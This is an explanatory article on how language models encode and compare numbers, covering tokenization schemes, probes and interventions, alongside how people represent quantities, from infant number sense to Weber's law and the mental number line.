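# How language models represent quantities, and when their numerical judgments can be trusted

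## How a language model takes in a number, and how researchers look inside it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, for every possible next piece of text, how likely that piece is to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people often ask them about quantities, such as whether a dose is too high, how likely a side effect is, or whether a blood value lies above a cut-off. The model receives a number as characters, in the same stream as the words around it, so any sense of size it has must come from processing those characters. Research on this process draws on interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, and on the psychology of number, which since the 1960s has measured how people compare written numbers.

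### From text to prediction

Before a language model reads a sentence such as "The patient takes 375 mg twice a day," a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads and writes. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion adjustable parameters, has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so it reads 375 as one token, while Mistral 7B reads the digits 3, 7 and 5 separately, as Levy and Geva explain in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024).

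The model then looks up each token's input embedding in a table. The embedding is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B, that is passed to the first layer. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so the 375 in "375 mg" and the 375 in "Room 375" start out identical. The tokens 374 and 375 have separate rows in the table, and any similarity between those rows comes from training.

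The model then passes each token through a series of processing steps called layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 of them. At every layer, the model updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. These models read from left to right, so the hidden state of 375 can include information from "The patient takes" but not from "mg", which comes later. The model can combine the amount and the unit only at the "mg" token or after it. In Mistral 7B, only the final 5 can represent the whole number, and only after a few layers have added information from the 3 and the 7. Researchers therefore usually read a number from its last token.

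After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the latest token into a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

After the text "The patient takes", the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, such as "375", "500" or "her". The software picks a token, often the most likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

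Developers train the model to predict the next token of existing text, adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is 375, the loss depends only on the probability of 375, so probability given to 374 raises the loss exactly as much as probability given to 9 or to "her". To address this, *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) proposes an additional loss that takes numerical distance into account. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) gives a one-digit example, in which 1 and 9 incur the same loss when the right token is 2. *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018) had already described the plain softmax model as one that treats words and numerals alike.

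Nothing in the training objective marks 375 as a size, which makes sense because the same digits may just label a hotel room or a bus route. The text itself pushes a model towards representing magnitude. A model with some information about size will better predict what follows "375 mg, well below the daily maximum of" than a model without it. Over enough such sentences, training can build up that information, but as a by-product and in whatever form happened to lower the loss.

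### Present, used and stated

"The model knows how large 375 is" can mean at least three things. Information about the number's size may be present in a hidden state, where an outside observer could read it. The model may use that information, so that changing it would change the output. Or the model's answer may include it.

A model's hidden states can contain much more accurate information about numbers than its answers show. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, gave seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters pairs of numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, and asked which was larger. Small predictors that read the models' hidden states picked the larger number in 93.5 to 98.9% of new pairs. The models' own answers were right for only 50 to 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In the extreme case, Llama-2-7B, the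 predictor was right for 98.4% of pairs and the model's own answers for 50.8%.

### Probes: is the information there?

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a property, such as a number's size, from hidden states. The commonest kind is linear: it multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Yuchi and colleagues fitted theirs by

$$(w^*, b^*) = \arg\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log_2 x_i - h_i\cdot w - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

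Here $x_i$ is the true value of the $i$-th number and $h_i$ is its hidden state at some layer. The list $w$ holds one weight per entry of the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. The last term discourages large weights, and the study set $\lambda = 1$. The logarithm makes a 10% error count the same for 375 as for 375,000. For 375 the target is about 8.55, and a reading of 8.60 corresponds to 388.

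On artificial prompts, predictions from the best layer of Mistral 7B had a median error of 2.3%, or about 9 for a number like 375. On numbers from real scientific papers, the median error was 19%, or about 70 for the same number. R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, fell from above 0.998 to 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues suspect that this is because numbers in papers play many different roles, which the model may store in different parts of the hidden state.

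A high probe score can also be meaningless. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, trained a linear probe on hidden states with 4,096 entries, using only 26 different numbers, and got a perfect R² of 1.0 at every layer. Just as a straight line can pass through any two points, a linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can in general match any 4,097 values exactly. It would have fit any other 26 values just as well, even with the penalty Cacioli placed on large weights. Cacioli reports this problem and relied on other checks, including whether the main direction along which the 26 hidden states differed followed the logarithm of size.

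The first defense is to score the probe on examples it was not trained on. This matters even for fairly large data sets. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe with 4,096 weights on Mistral 7B, using 4,000 numbers from scientific papers, so a perfect fit to the training data would have been worthless as evidence there too. Their R² of 0.51 is informative because they measured it on numbers outside the training set.

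A second defense tests how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019): researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels, which only the probe itself can have learned, and compare. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

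*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of a good result on parity, a yes-or-no task where guessing is right 50% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the true labels scored at least 99.97%.

A probe that passes both checks may still have found a pattern that holds only for the kind of text it was trained on. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe only on ordinary decimals and tested it on scientific notation, R² was 0.56. Training on scientific notation and testing on decimals gave 0.34. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the model may encode it in a form the probe cannot detect. Levy and Geva recovered the exact number in under 1% of cases when they probed for the whole number, and in about 91% when they probed Llama 3 8B digit by digit. Even an accurate probe does not show that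 the model uses the information the probe found.

### Interventions: does the model use it?

To test whether a model uses information in its hidden state, researchers change that state and let the model continue running. This is called an intervention, and its strength is that it tests a falsifiable prediction about the output.

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "375+0=", to which the model answers 375. At layer 3, they altered the part of the hidden state that their probe had linked to the tens digit, in a way that should turn the 7 into a 2. If the model relies on that part, it should then answer 325. They repeated this for each digit of every number from 0 to 999. The output was exactly as predicted in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the hundreds and the units. In roughly half of all cases it was close, for instance with the right digit changed but off by one.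 By comparison, a random number would match the prediction 0.1% of the time, and an intervention that treated the number as a single quantity succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The model does use what the probe found, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the many misses could mean that the hidden state holds other copies of the number, or that some information had moved on before layer 3.

An intervention can also show that a clear pattern in a model's hidden states has little effect on its answers. Cacioli had Llama-3-8B-Instruct compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and pushed its hidden states in the direction that stood for larger numbers. At layer 5, this moved the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as pushes in random directions. At layer 23, where the spacing of the hidden states followed numerical size most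 closely, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one. If this held generally, researchers who look for the layer with the clearest pattern would often be studying the wrong layer. But the difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral 7B, at 2.9 against 2.3 times the effect of a random push, so it is too early to call this a rule.

The model may still use magnitude at layer 23, even though Cacioli found no effect there. Cacioli pushed along only one direction, and the model may read size from several directions at once or in a way that a straight push does not disturb. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* makes a related point, that deleting a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information. A second copy may remain, and researchers could look for it by training a new probe after the deletion.

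### Questions: what does the model state?

The third method is to ask the model a question and score its answer. This measures what a user would get, and it is the only method outsiders can use on closed models, because they have no access to the hidden states. Yuchi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model, answered 94% of their comparisons correctly, but they could not probe it, and they say it remains unknown whether larger models encode numbers in the same way. Similarly, almost none of the evidence from inside models comes from the strongest systems of late 2026.

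Researchers can learn little from an answer alone about why a model gave it. Llama-2-7B did badly on the comparisons because it always chose the number in the same position as the answer in the prompt's one worked example, regardless of the numbers' sizes. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, the model's choices swapped as well. A wrong answer may thus come from missing information, from information that the model does not use, or from a misreading of the task. A right answer is also hard to interpret, because the model's training text may have contained the same fact.

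### Answering at once, writing out steps, calling a calculator

All of these experiments made the models answer more or less immediately. Yuchi and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4.1 to "Just answer with a number." A model that must produce its answer in the next token has only one pass through its layers to work it out.

Suppose a doctor prescribes 25 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 15 kg, and someone asks a model for the dose. If the model answers at once, it has to get from 25 and 15 to 375 in a single pass. If it first writes "15 × 25 = 15 × 20 + 15 × 5 = 300 + 75", later passes can use each intermediate result, so no single pass has to do much. Developers train reasoning models to write out such steps before they answer. With a calculator, the model writes only the expression, and another program computes the result and returns it as text. The multiplication is then reliable,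 but the model can still set up the problem incorrectly, for example by treating a weight in pounds as kilograms, and it needs some sense of size to find the result suspicious.

In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tests models separately with direct answers and with extended reasoning. Ni also makes a useful distinction between numeracy, the ability to read, represent, compare and manipulate quantities, and mathematics, which involves abstract reasoning and proof. Ni's account of how leading models make mistakes in elementary arithmetic is less useful now, because it relies on benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 and on familiar errors such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9.

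Language models in late 2026 can solve research problems in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). Since models can do mathematics, the remaining question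 is where their unaided judgment of quantity fails, as when a model approves a prescription for 3,750 mg without written steps or a proof checker.

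## How people represent quantities

A nurse who sees 3,750 mg on a chart that usually lists 375 mg may notice something wrong before doing any arithmetic. Many psychologists attribute such reactions to an approximate sense of magnitude, which adults share with infants and many animals. The nurse needs a different system, exact symbolic numbers, to know that 3,750 is exactly ten times 375. People learn this system through counting, number words and school.

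### The approximate sense of magnitude

Infants can tell some numbers of things apart long before they can count. In *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, Xu and Spelke (2000) repeatedly showed 16 six-month-olds either 8 or 16 dots, in changing arrangements, until most of them lost interest. The infants then saw both numbers in turn. On average they looked at the new number for 6.2 seconds and at the familiar one for 4.7 seconds, and 12 of the 16 looked longer at the new number. Infants might react to the total area of the dots rather than their number, so Xu and Spelke made the 8 dots larger during the first phase to match the total area of the 16. When they repeated the experiment on another 16 infants, using 8 and 12 dots, they found no sign that the infants noticed the difference.

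Precision improves with age. Wang and Feigenson (2020) tested 128 four-month-olds, who reacted when the number changed by a factor of four but were less precise than the six-month-olds in earlier studies.

Very small sets are an exception. In earlier experiments, infants distinguished 2 dots from 3 but not 4 from 6, although the ratio is the same. Xu and Spelke suggest that infants keep track of up to about three objects as individuals and represent larger numbers approximately. Feigenson et al. (2004) likewise describe two core systems that people share with other species, one for large approximate magnitudes and one for small numbers of individual objects, neither of which can represent exactly 375.

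### Weber's law and the Weber fraction

The infants' success depended on the ratio between the two numbers. This is an example of Weber's law, which is that the smallest difference people can reliably notice grows in proportion to the quantities they compare. People who see dots without counting them find it much harder to tell 100 from 102 than 10 from 12. Both pairs differ by 2, but 12 is 20% more than 10, while 102 is only 2% more than 100. Telling 100 dots from 120 would be as easy as telling 10 from 12.

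The Weber fraction, $w$, measures how precise a person is. In a standard model, a set of $n$ dots produces an internal impression that varies from one occasion to the next around $n$, with a standard deviation of $w \times n$. The chance of picking the larger of two sets is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|n_1-n_2|}{w\sqrt{n_1^2+n_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the two numbers are equal. With $w = 0.12$, a typical value for an adult, the model predicts 86% correct for 10 against 12, 55% for 100 against 102, and 86% again for 100 against 120.

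People differ a good deal in how precisely they judge quantities. *Individual differences in non-verbal number acuity correlate with maths achievement* (Halberda, Mazzocco and Feigenson, 2008) found a mean Weber fraction of 0.279 among 64 teenagers, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The model predicts that someone with the mean value would be correct only 68% of the time when comparing 10 items with 12. Adults average about 0.11, but according to the NICHD, the US child-health institute, about one adult in eight is less precise than a typical 11-year-old.

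Some of this variation comes from the tests. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018), in *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, pooled more than 68 studies and found that young adults' average Weber fractions ranged from below 10% to above 60%. They examined how this range relates to the programs that generate the dot pictures, since the designer of such a program must choose whether larger sets also cover more area or spread over more space. A Weber fraction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task that produced it, including when researchers compute one for a language model.

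### Exact numbers

*Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (Pica, Lemer and colleagues, 2004) examines how much of arithmetic depends on number words. The study tested 10 French speakers and 55 speakers of Mundurucu, a language of the Brazilian Amazon with words only for the numbers 1 to 5. Even those words are imprecise. When Mundurucu speakers saw five dots, they used the word for 5 on only 28% of trials, and they also used it for 6, 7, 8 or 9 dots.

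The Mundurucu nevertheless did well at approximation. When shown two sets of 20 to 80 dots, even the youngest group picked the larger one 70.5% of the time. The Weber fraction was 0.17 for the Mundurucu and 0.12 for the French. In another test, participants watched two sets of dots drop into a can and judged whether the total was larger or smaller than a third set. Every Mundurucu group got at least 80.7% right, and the Mundurucu were as precise as the French on this test.

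The results differed for exact subtraction, where participants saw up to eight dots go into the can and some come out, and had to say whether 0, 1 or 2 were left. The Mundurucu could name all these answers, but their accuracy fell quickly as the starting number grew, while the French speakers' accuracy barely changed. So approximate arithmetic does not require words for large numbers, but exact arithmetic seems to require something the French speakers had learned and the Mundurucu had not. It may be the words themselves, or the routine of counting with them, as the Mundurucu rarely counted even within the range they could name. Da Silva Sinha notes that researchers still disagree about how far language and written notation shape the representation of exact large numbers.

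### The triple-code model

Educated adults can move between the two systems within a second. To explain how, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed the triple-code model, in which people represent a number in three formats: as a string of digits (375), as words ("three hundred seventy-five"), and as an approximate magnitude, a region on a mental number line. Each format relies on different brain areas, and people translate between them as the task demands. A person can see that 375 is odd by looking at the last digit. Most people recall that seven times eight is fifty-six by retrieving a memorized phrase. They use the approximate magnitude to judge that 375 is much more than 40.

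If the formats are separate, brain damage should be able to impair one and spare another. Lemer et al. (2003) tested this prediction in two patients. One, with damage to the parietal lobe, had more trouble with subtraction than with multiplication and was slow with sets of dots, as expected if the magnitude code were faulty. The other, who had a language disorder, had more trouble with multiplication than with subtraction and judged dots normally. Two patients are a small sample, but their opposite deficits are hard to explain if all arithmetic relies on a single representation.

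### Comparing two digits

People compare groups of dots by approximate number, which is unsurprising because dots have no symbols attached. They could compare written digits differently. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, considered several possibilities. People might have memorized which number is larger for every pair of digits, in which case the numerical difference between the digits should have little effect on how long the comparison takes. They might count from one digit to the other, in which case digits further apart in value should take longer. Or they might compare the digits much as they compare two line lengths or two weights.

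Moyer and Landauer timed people as they picked the larger of two digits, and the times favored the last of these accounts. People were faster when the digits were farther apart. The times also fitted an equation that the psychologist Alan Welford had proposed for judgments of physical magnitudes:

$$\text{time} = a + k\,\log\frac{L}{L-S}$$

Here $L$ is the larger number and $S$ the smaller, $a$ covers the time needed to see the digits and press a key, and $k$ is a positive constant. With natural logarithms, the last term is $0.12k$ when comparing 1 with 9, $0.69k$ for 1 with 2, and $2.20k$ for 8 with 9.

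These three pairs illustrate the main regularities, which Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, set out in a review of the human evidence:

- The distance effect: the larger the difference $|n_1-n_2|$, the faster the comparison, so people compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2.
- The size effect: at the same difference, people compare larger numbers more slowly, so 8 and 9 take longer than 1 and 2.
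- The ratio effect: the larger the ratio $\max(n_1,n_2)/\min(n_1,n_2)$, the faster the comparison. The ratio is 1.125 for 8 and 9, 2 for 1 and 2, and 9 for 1 and 9, which matches the order from slowest to fastest.

People compare two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) mistakenly states that comparison time increases with distance, though its example has 1 and 9 compared faster than 1 and 2.

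People show all three effects with digits, number words and sets of objects, but the effects are limited evidence for a mental number line. Distance effects also occur when people compare the lengths of bars or the remembered sizes of objects, so they may come from a general way of comparing magnitudes. Some psychologists have also suspected that digits close in value look more alike. This resemblance may explain why people are slow to decide whether two close digits are the same, but later experiments found that numerical meaning also had an effect when people had to say which digit was larger.

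### Where people put numbers on a line

Researchers can study the spacing of the mental number line more directly by asking people to place numbers on a physical one. Young children in the United States, given a line from 0 to 100, may put 10 near the middle. Their placements become more evenly spaced between about first and fourth grade, but they have grown up with rulers and numbered elevator buttons, so it is hard to separate the effects of schooling from those of maturation.

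For this reason, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008) gave the task to 33 Mundurucu adults and children in *Log or Linear?*. A computer screen showed a line with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. Participants first did two practice trials, which used only the end values. They then saw sets of dots or heard tones, Mundurucu number words or Portuguese number words, and pointed to where each number belonged on the line.

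On average, the Mundurucu put 3 or 4 in the middle of the line. The midpoint of a line from 1 to 10 is 5.5 if the numbers are evenly spaced, and $\sqrt{1\times 10}\approx 3.2$ if the line is logarithmic, with equal ratios taking up equal distances. The compression was moderate, since a straight line explained about 92% of the variation in the average placements. But adding a logarithmic term improved the fit for dots, tones and Mundurucu words, and marginally for Portuguese words.

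American adults spaced numerals and sets of 1 to 10 dots evenly. They compressed only sets of 10 to 100 dots and sequences of tones, which are harder to count. The most educated Mundurucu spaced Portuguese number words evenly but still compressed Mundurucu words and dots, so the same person can have an even scale for one notation and a compressed scale for another. Dehaene and colleagues conclude that people start with a logarithmic intuition and acquire a linear one through education.

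Some people probably lack this intuition. According to a review in *More linear than log?*, Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea placed numbers only at the two ends of the line, and some of the Mundurucu did too. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* explains that people may count on their fingers and toes, and so assign numbers to places on the body, without treating equal numerical steps as equal distances.

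Even where people use the whole line, their placements may reflect a strategy. *Money counts* explains that someone placing 30 on a line from 0 to 100 might first find the halfway point and then estimate what proportion of the line is left. *Fast or Slow?* mentions another account, in which children have two evenly spaced scales, one for units and one for tens. A steep line up to 10 followed by a flatter one looks much like a logarithmic curve.

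### A logarithmic line, or a linear one with growing noise?

Weber's law is consistent with two models of how people space numbers internally. In the logarithmic model, the mental number line is logarithmic and equally blurry everywhere, so 10 and 12 are as far apart as 100 and 120, and people confuse the two pairs equally often. In the linear model, numbers are evenly spaced but the blur grows in proportion to the number. This makes 100 and 120 ten times as far apart as 10 and 12, but the blur is also ten times as wide, so people again confuse the two pairs equally often. With a Weber fraction of 0.12, the linear model predicts 85.7% correct answers when people compare 10 with 12, and the logarithmic model predicts 85.9%, a difference too small for any ordinary experiment to detect.

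Jessica Cantlon and colleagues therefore objected that the Mundurucu might have an evenly spaced mental number line. They suggested that the participants had judged how similar each number was to the numbers at the ends, and similarity depends on ratios. In *Response to Comment on “Log or Linear?”*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009) replied that this explanation requires people to have separate internal measures for distance and similarity, and to use the similarity measure when asked about distance. It also doesn't explain why educated Mundurucu would switch to the distance measure for Portuguese number words but not for Mundurucu ones.

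Dehaene and colleagues also noted that the shape of people's errors could separate the two models. Suppose people repeatedly estimate a set of 20 dots. If their errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, they will answer below 10 as often as above 40, since both are off by a factor of two. If the errors are symmetric on a linear scale, they will answer below 10 as often as above 30. Dehaene and colleagues wrote that all results up to then favored the logarithmic model. The most direct evidence came from recordings in monkeys, where individual neurons respond most to a preferred number and less to others, with responses falling off symmetrically on a logarithmic axis.

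That evidence is stronger than evidence from the number-line task, where people's answers may depend on the strategies they use. But a logarithmic code in neurons is compatible with a learned linear scale for numerals, and Dehaene and colleagues think educated adults have both.

### Why compression might be efficient

A brain has a limited number of neurons, so it cannot represent every quantity with equal precision. According to the theory of efficient coding, a system with limited capacity should devote more of it to the inputs it receives most often. Small numbers are much more common than large ones in everyday life. If the frequency of a number $n$ is roughly proportional to $1/n$, the theory implies that the brain should compress numbers logarithmically.

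Suppose that a system must represent quantities from 1 to 1,000 with only 30 distinguishable levels. It conveys the most information if it uses all the levels equally often. With frequencies proportional to $1/n$, the share of quantities below $n$ is

$$F(n)=\frac{\int_1^n \frac{dx}{x}}{\int_1^{1000}\frac{dx}{x}}=\frac{\ln n}{\ln 1000}$$

A third of all quantities therefore lie between 1 and 10, a third between 10 and 100, and a third between 100 and 1,000. To use the levels equally, the system must give ten to each range, which makes the scale logarithmic. The top of each level is then 26% higher than the bottom. On an evenly spaced scale, the lowest level would cover 1 to about 34 and receive half of all quantities, while the highest would receive only 0.5%.

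In 2008, Dehaene and colleagues compared the logarithmic code to an engineer's slide rule, which covers several orders of magnitude with the same relative precision throughout.

The conclusion depends on what counts as efficient. If the aim is to keep the average absolute error small, the density of levels should be proportional to the square root of the frequency. Frequencies of $1/n$ would then give a scale proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, which is less compressed than a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale would require frequencies of $1/n^2$. Steven Piantadosi applied this square-root rule in *A rational analysis of the approximate number system* (2016) and found that the frequencies of number words in text fell steeply enough to give a logarithmic scale. Efficient coding is therefore a plausible explanation for compression, but this does not prove that evolution selected compression for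 its efficiency. The argument also applies to any system with limited capacity that learns from such frequencies, so compression in a language model would not by itself show that the model works like a brain.

### Numbers of several digits

The experiments with single digits don't show whether people turn 47 into one magnitude or compare its 4 and its 7 separately. Dehaene et al. (1990) had people compare two-digit numbers with a fixed standard, such as 65. If people looked at the tens first and used the units only when the tens were equal, 51 and 59 should take equally long to compare with 65. But response times fell as the distance from the standard grew, and they didn't jump at the edge of the sixties when the standard was 65, though they did jump at decade boundaries when it was 55 or 66.

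These results fit the idea that people represent a two-digit number as a single magnitude, but they could also arise if people process the tens and units at the same time and the units interfere. To test this, Dehaene and colleagues showed the units digit slightly before the tens digit. If the units were interfering, showing them early should have increased their influence. Their influence did not change, so Dehaene and colleagues favored the single-magnitude explanation.

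Nuerk, Weger and Willmes (2001), in *Decade breaks in the mental number line?*, found evidence that people process tens and units digits separately by showing them two numbers at once. The numbers 42 and 57 differ by 15, as do 47 and 62. The first pair is compatible because the larger number has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit. The second is incompatible because the larger number has the smaller units digit. People are slower to pick the larger number in incompatible pairs, which psychologists call the unit-decade compatibility effect.

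A single magnitude cannot explain this, because the overall difference is the same. The tens digits cannot explain it either, because they are farther apart in 47 and 62, which should make that pair easier. The units must affect the comparison even though they are irrelevant to the answer. The participants spoke German, in which 47 is "seven-and-forty", but English speakers also show the effect with written digits. People probably use both the whole magnitude and the separate digits, and a fixed standard may simply make the interference from the units harder to see.

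The leftmost digit can also have too much influence on how large a number seems. A price of $2.99 seems noticeably lower than $3.00, while $3.59 and $3.60 seem almost the same. This left-digit effect differs from anchoring, in which a previously seen number pulls a later estimate towards it.

Doctors' decisions show a similar jump. Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, studied US patients who went to hospital with a heart attack within two weeks of their 80th birthday. Surgeons performed bypass surgery on 7.0% of those about to turn 80 and 5.3% of those who had just turned 80. A few weeks of age make almost no medical difference, so the number 80 itself probably influenced the decisions. The data cannot show whether doctors perceived 80 as much more than 79 or treated "over 80" as a category with its own habits and rules.

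## How numbers are split into tokens

GPT-4's tokenizer splits a dose of 375 mg into the token 375 followed by the unit, and a dose of 3750 mg into 375, then 0, then the unit. If the preceding words are the same, the model's hidden state at the token 375 is also the same, because the 0 comes later. The extra 0 is the only token that distinguishes the correct dose from one ten times too high. If the larger dose is written with a comma, as 3,750 mg, the number becomes the tokens 3, a comma and 750. Model families split numbers by different rules, which affect how hard it is for a model to learn each digit's place value.

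### Four ways to cut 1234567

Early tokenizers treated numbers like any other text. Byte pair encoding, the usual way to build a tokenizer, starts with single characters. It joins the two neighbors that occur together most often in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that this split numbers irregularly for GPT-3. A number such as 710 could have its own token while 711 did not, and two four-digit numbers could be split in different places. A model then has to learn the size of one number from a single token and the size of the next number from two.

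Developers have replaced these learned chunks with more regular schemes. One is to give each digit its own token, so that 1234567 becomes 1|2|3|4|5|6|7. This needs only ten number tokens but makes long sequences. Another is to have a token for every string of one to three digits and to cut longer numbers into groups of three. Starting from the left gives 123|456|7, and starting from the right gives 1|234|567. The groups then have these values:

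$$123|456|7 = 123\times 10^4 + 456\times 10 + 7$$

$$1|234|567 = 1\times 10^6 + 234\times 10^3 + 567$$

When a tokenizer groups digits from the right, the last group always counts ones, the group before it thousands, and the one before that millions. If it groups them from the left, the second-to-last group may count tens, hundreds or thousands, depending on the number's length.

Dietz and Klakow (2025) ran into this problem in *IGC* when they built a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, which groups digits from the left. A small trained module read the digits from the model's hidden states and passed them to the calculator, but it had serious trouble when the calculator lined numbers up at the units digit, as people do on paper. Lining them up at the first digit solved the problem.

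### When a sum gains a digit

Grouping from the left does the most damage when a sum has more digits than the numbers that went into it. Singh and Strouse use the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The two groupings are

$$830|208|0 \;+\; 352|945|6 \;=\; 118|315|36$$

$$8|302|080 \;+\; 3|529|456 \;=\; 11|831|536$$

In the second line, each group of the answer is the sum of the groups in the same position: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In the first line, 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry from the next group makes it 1183. The answer's first token can hold only three digits, so it is 118, and the 3 moves into the next token, shifting every later group by one digit.

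Singh and Strouse measured how grouping digits from the right affected addition in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 90 problems with numbers of 7 to 9 digits, and gave the models eight worked examples before each problem. OpenAI's interface accepts text rather than tokens, so they added commas to the numbers to make the tokenizer group the digits this way. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

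The grouping itself is the most likely reason commas helped. Their being common in training text might also have mattered, but GPT-3.5 did about equally well when Singh and Strouse replaced them with spaces, periods, dollar signs or number signs. Commas also add tokens, which give the model more passes in which to compute, but adding separators at the left-hand group boundaries, or extra spaces around the plus sign, did not produce the gain.

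On a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 did about as well with left grouping as with right grouping when the answer was as long as one of the two numbers. When the answer was longer than both, its accuracy with left grouping fell to 8.25%. In nearly all of these failures, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, often by more than one. The number of carries made no clear difference. Singh and Strouse do not know the mechanism, but the fourth digit is the one that has to move from the first group to the second, like the 3 in the example. Nearly all the remaining errors, with either grouping, were off by one in the last digit of a token.

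When the worked examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite a problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. It could convert between the groupings in writing, but did not do so within a single forward pass.

The gap was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and smaller still in GPT-4's June 2023 version. It grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. They think larger models learn to overcome an awkward grouping. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the model sizes or training data needed to test it.

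People also read long numbers in groups, counted from the right. An English speaker reads 1,234,567 as one million, two hundred thirty-four thousand, five hundred sixty-seven. But children learn at school what each place is worth, and to line up the units digits before adding. A model's training text contains the same lessons, but a rule about "the third digit from the right" is hard to apply to the token 830, because the model doesn't receive its digits separately. It has to learn from examples that this token consists of an 8, a 3 and a 0. Models largely do learn this, since Levy and Geva could read individual digits from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B.

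### What newer models do

Developers have not settled on one scheme.

| Scheme | 1234567 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Learned chunks | depends on the tokenizer | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 |
| Single digits | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen, Gemini 2.5 |
| Groups of three from the left | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 |
| Groups of three from the right | 1, 234, 567 | Trinity Large |

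OpenAI's newer open models also have a token for every number of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer of its recent Claude models. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) could count the tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 used for a sum but could not see where the tokenizer split it.

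Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, groups digits from the right because of Singh and Strouse's results. They do not report how much this helped. Their first rule for finding the groups took minutes on some documents with very long strings of digits, so they replaced it with a faster procedure that produces the same groups for strings of up to 510 digits.

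In the closest recent repeat of the comma experiment, Reddy and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro 336 arithmetic problems with and without separators. Some models did at least as well with ordinary American commas as without them, so the large gain of 2023 seems to have shrunk. But the problems covered all four operations and included numbers as short as one digit, so many could not have triggered the old failure. Nobody seems to have repeated the original test on the strongest models of late 2026.

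Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on numbers with separators, and Reddy and colleagues suspect that its single-digit tokens contributed. Other results make this doubtful. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested addition and subtraction of numbers with up to 15 significant digits. With its reasoning set to the minimum, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 82.2% of the problems exactly, compared with 76.6% for GPT-5 and 50.0% for Llama 4 Maverick, which both use multi-digit tokens. These models differ in many other ways, so the ranking does not show that single-digit tokens are better.

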